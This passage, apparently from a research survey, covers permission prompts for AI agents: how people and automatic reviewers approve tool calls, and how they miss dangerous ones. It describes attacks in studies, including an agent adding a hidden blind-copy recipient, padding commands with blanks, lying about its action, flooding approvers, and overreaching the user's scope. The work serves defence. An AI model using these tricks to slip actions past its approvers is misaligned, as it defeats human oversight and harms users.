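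5. Just before the action takes effect, a final check confirms that the code and configuration are the ones in the record.

Let v be the original version and r the recorded replacement. If A(t) is the set of versions that may run the call at time t, then for any later time t′

A(t′) ⊆ A(t) ⊆ {v, r}

so the set can shrink but never grow. An operator who later certifies another version as safe can use it for new calls, but not for one that is already waiting.

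The replacement also has to suit the particular call. Either a person reviews it, or software works out from the source code the set of effects, E(r), that the call could have on the new version. The software accepts the replacement only if

E(r) ⊆ K

where K is the set of effects that the approval allows. For a private GitHub repository, K excludes anything public. Version 1.3 therefore passes for a call that explicitly requests a private repository and fails for one that leaves out the setting.

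Kim and Kang compared this rule with simpler ones on six waiting calls. The model had written all six calls for version 1.4, which the operator then replaced with version 1.3.

| Rule | Three calls that request "private" | Three calls that omit the setting | New approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | None run | None run | 6 |
| Reject the replacement for all calls | None run | None run | 6 |
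| Accept the replacement for all calls | All run, private | All run, public | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | All run, private | None run | 3 |

Running calls only on the original version is just as safe and much simpler. The fuller system preserves approvals for calls whose effect hasn't changed, which matters most to an organization that updates its servers often and has many calls waiting. In a test across several machines, the fuller system added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call.

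The automated check depends on an expert-written profile for each tool, which lists the parts of the code and the effects to examine. With four profiles, the check handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes and referred the other three to a person, but Kim and Kang had chosen those releases around known differences. The check could also approve an unsafe replacement if a profile overlooked an effect.

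The system also assumes that the records of which code is running are accurate. It protects against a rollback or a misdirected call, but not against an operator who registers malicious code as a legitimate release. The firm in the payment example couldn't use the system without the payment service's cooperation, because the service chooses which version runs on its own machines.

An easier precaution is to include every consequential setting in the call before approval. In the GitHub test, a call that explicitly set the repository to private created a private one on both versions, and an approver could have seen that setting in the prompt. This wouldn't help with the Git server, where the same argument has a different effect in each release.

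## What human and automated approvers notice

Having the agent spell out every consequential setting in a call protects the user only if the approver notices when one is wrong. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper approves a payment of 2,000 dollars to an account that doesn't belong to Northgate. Binding the approval to the exact call and including a nonce prevents the payment from being altered or repeated, but the money still goes to the wrong account.

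Researchers have tested people, programs that imitate people, and language models as approvers. The results aren't interchangeable, because a model may read every character of an approval prompt that a tired developer skims.

### How often people accept prompts

Claude Code's users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't show that, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer accepts 99 percent. Anthropic also found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some dialogs, though people are more likely to disagree with a plan than with a command to run the tests.

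The steps users take to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

Similar habits appear in reports of things going wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but accepting it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

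In the user study of ConLeash, Li and colleagues found that 13 of 16 participants used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that practitioners' scrutiny varied with trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. They therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a host turned a run of approvals into a standing permission, it might be relying on approvals that users gave only out of fatigue.

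### What people miss

Anthropic measured approval mistakes in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had accepted and allowed six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

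The testers might have been more careful with their own projects than in a practice environment, where a destructive command couldn't harm anything of theirs. Fatigue could explain the decline, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster than the others. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused in this test. Even so, 13.6 percent is a very low rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

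In a smaller experiment that varied the prompt, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

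| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests accepted | Harmless requests accepted | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

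Participants who saw the exact arguments, the details that binding protects, still accepted 43 percent of the unsafe requests. In most of these requests, the evidence of a violation was in earlier steps. The last version of the prompt combined those steps in one statement, which said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. After adjustment, this version had an unsafe approval rate 7.9 percentage points lower than the plain log, but the advantage is uncertain because the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

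Participants took about twice as long with the fuller prompts as with the short description, and rated them as considerably more work. A developer who rarely sees an unsafe request would probably be less alert than volunteers for whom every second request was unsafe.

People also have trouble noticing that an agent is misleading them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with a compromised agent. In one task, participants chose a job candidate with help from an agent that had been manipulated by a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed the attack. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. Otherwise, they often increased trust in the agent, because participants took them as a sign of openness. The tasks did not center on approval prompts, so the 8.6 percent isn't directly comparable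 with Anthropic's 13.6 percent.

These problems are older than AI agents. Studies from 2010 to 2013, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found that few phone users paid attention to permission screens, that people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar, and that a warning's design made a large difference.

### Showing the call instead of the agent's description

An approver who reads only the agent's own description of a call can't detect what the agent leaves out. Kodathala and colleagues address this in ASU with a card that the gateway builds from the stored call. The card's title lists every recipient, and each value appears in quotation marks with its type. Visible markers replace hidden characters, so an agent can't push a harmful command off the screen with thousands of blanks. Any explanation from the agent goes in a separate box labeled untrusted.

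To test the card, the researchers used 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, and saw the user's original task with each one. In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to another address without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card.

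| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The card built from the call | 98% | 16% |

The 30 percent is mostly due to missing information rather than poor judgment. No model caught a hidden recipient from the agent's description, because the description didn't mention one. But the models caught 96 percent of lookalike web addresses without the card, because the description repeated them. When shown the card, the models had the most trouble with attacks that replaced a value with another plausible one, but they still refused 88 percent of them.

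The researchers had put placeholder text where a real message or report would be, a flaw that the models cited in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2 percent. The placeholders don't explain the card's success against attacks, because the models would still have caught 92 percent of attacks if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

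The researchers wrote a small number of test requests by hand, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real use. The large difference between the two displays is more reliable, because every model improved.

In the researchers' audit of agent runtimes, only OpenClaw came with a comparable display, a card that made invisible characters visible and limited the length of values. MCP's Python SDK passed on a server's message unchanged, including its 400 blank characters.

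### Simulated approvers and floods of prompts

Kodathala and colleagues also tested the card on their simulated approvers, using AgentDojo tasks in which the agent lied about its action. When the prompt showed only the agent's description of the action, 54 percent of attacks succeeded. With the card, 3 percent succeeded against an approver that compared the card with the task. Against an approver programmed to believe any text from the agent, the rate stayed at 54 percent with the card, but fell to 5 percent when the researchers removed the agent's explanation. The explanation made almost no difference to the 15 language models. Nobody has tested whether it misleads people.

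A compromised agent can also flood the approver with requests in the hope that one will be accepted. Without limits on requests, flooding succeeded in every trial against a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked details. ASU allows one open prompt per session and six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, flooding still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials.

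The arithmetic shows why limits only partly help. If an approver wrongly accepts a harmful request with probability p, and the attacker gets n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an approver has a 20 percent chance of accepting a dangerous request, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Limits on attempts reduce the number of tries but don't change the chance that each one is accepted. Anthropic's testers accepted 86 percent of dangerous commands, so an attacker would rarely need a second prompt against approvers like them.

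In the tests of standing permissions, ASU's "allow similar" option protected a fairly attentive approver but put a careless one at risk, because that approver's single click also authorized later calls.

The researchers also simulated fatigue by making each prompt increase the chance that the approver would accept the next one. Asking about every action let 35 percent of attacks through, while never asking let 62 percent through. Asking only about amounts and new payees let 31 percent through, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so these results can't determine how often a real product should ask.

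### What automatic reviewers catch

Many users no longer see most approval prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a model reviews tool calls, the default for several Claude Code plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent's justifications and instructions planted in a file can't influence the decision. But if an agent tries to cancel a particular job, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. A fast first check errs toward blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

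Anthropic's engineering post reports that the original version blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's authorization. Because there were only 52 real actions, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

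Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later helped Anthropic find weaknesses, and the miss rate on its artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, found that no planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance.

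Automatic reviewers do much worse when the user's request is unclear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such reviewers on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54 percent of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 80 percent, and OpenAI's Codex's approved 93 percent.

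For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so reviewers couldn't reliably apply it. Switching to stronger models didn't solve the problem. When the researchers added one statement of the permitted scope, the reviewers approved only 8 to 26 percent of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. With the statement added, the agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

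The researchers took these statements from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the restriction, and even then a reviewer may not enforce it. Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 76 actions it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because the likely harm was small.

Li and colleagues' replay of auto mode appears to give a much worse result, but it measured something else.

| Test of Claude Code's automatic reviewer | What the reviewer should have stopped | Share stopped |
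|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers' sessions | Clearly dangerous commands | 89% |
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | Real actions beyond the user's authorization | 83% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | Actions outside an unstated scope | 46% of 24 |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | The same actions | 92% of 24 |
| Li and colleagues | Calls beyond what the user had already approved | 2% of 291 |

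Li and colleagues counted any call that crossed an earlier boundary, whether or not it was dangerous. They describe the two systems as complementary and don't call the 2 percent a defect, but the figure means that auto mode can't replace a record of what the user has approved.

### How often an agent should ask

The best support for asking the user about every consequential tool call comes from Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In that experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

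| Approach | Overreaching actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user about every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets standing rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People blocked overreaching actions most often when they were asked every time, but they still approved 40 percent of them. They probably wanted some of these actions, since at least 84 percent of those asked in each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. A session of 18 prompts is also too short to show the fatigue that Anthropic found after 50.

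Fewer, well-placed checks may work better on long tasks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when to ask the user for a check by weighing the time it takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. This method reduced the time per task by 13.5 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of 48 participants preferred it. The study covered ordinary mistakes, not attacks.

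Bounded permissions seem to work better than broad standing rules. Yan's standing rules did worst because they settled little in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then accepted two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Li and colleagues had more success with ConLeash, which let 41.9 percent of calls through under limits users had already approved. Fifteen of their 16 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts. Timing and detail may explain the difference. Yan asked people in advance about categories as broad as spending money, while ConLeash proposed limits when a specific call was on the screen. The drawback is that one careless choice authorizes many later calls.

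A model can review an agent's tool use in the user's place. It doesn't tire, and it did far better than Anthropic's testers. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. The mode takes some extra computing and makes mistakes that nobody sees, particularly when the request was vague. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In Li and colleagues' study, 14 of 16 participants would use it only for low-stakes tasks.

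A sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach, limits the damage a bad command can do, which makes many approval prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolation even with automatic review. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need network access weaken the isolation.

Software can also enforce a user's restriction without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden transfers. With one agent, 52 of 120 malicious test runs ended in an unsafe action without the monitor, compared with 6 with it. Completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the monitor's records of the agent's steps were incomplete, it blocked much more legitimate work, and the completion rate fell to 77 percent.

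A sandbox can't contain a payment, because the money has to leave the firm's account. The firm could still let its agent read invoices and prepare payments in a sandbox, and ask the bookkeeper to approve only the transfer. The bookkeeper would then see one prompt a week for Northgate instead of dozens a day. Fewer prompts should help, but even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers accepted about five out of six dangerous commands.
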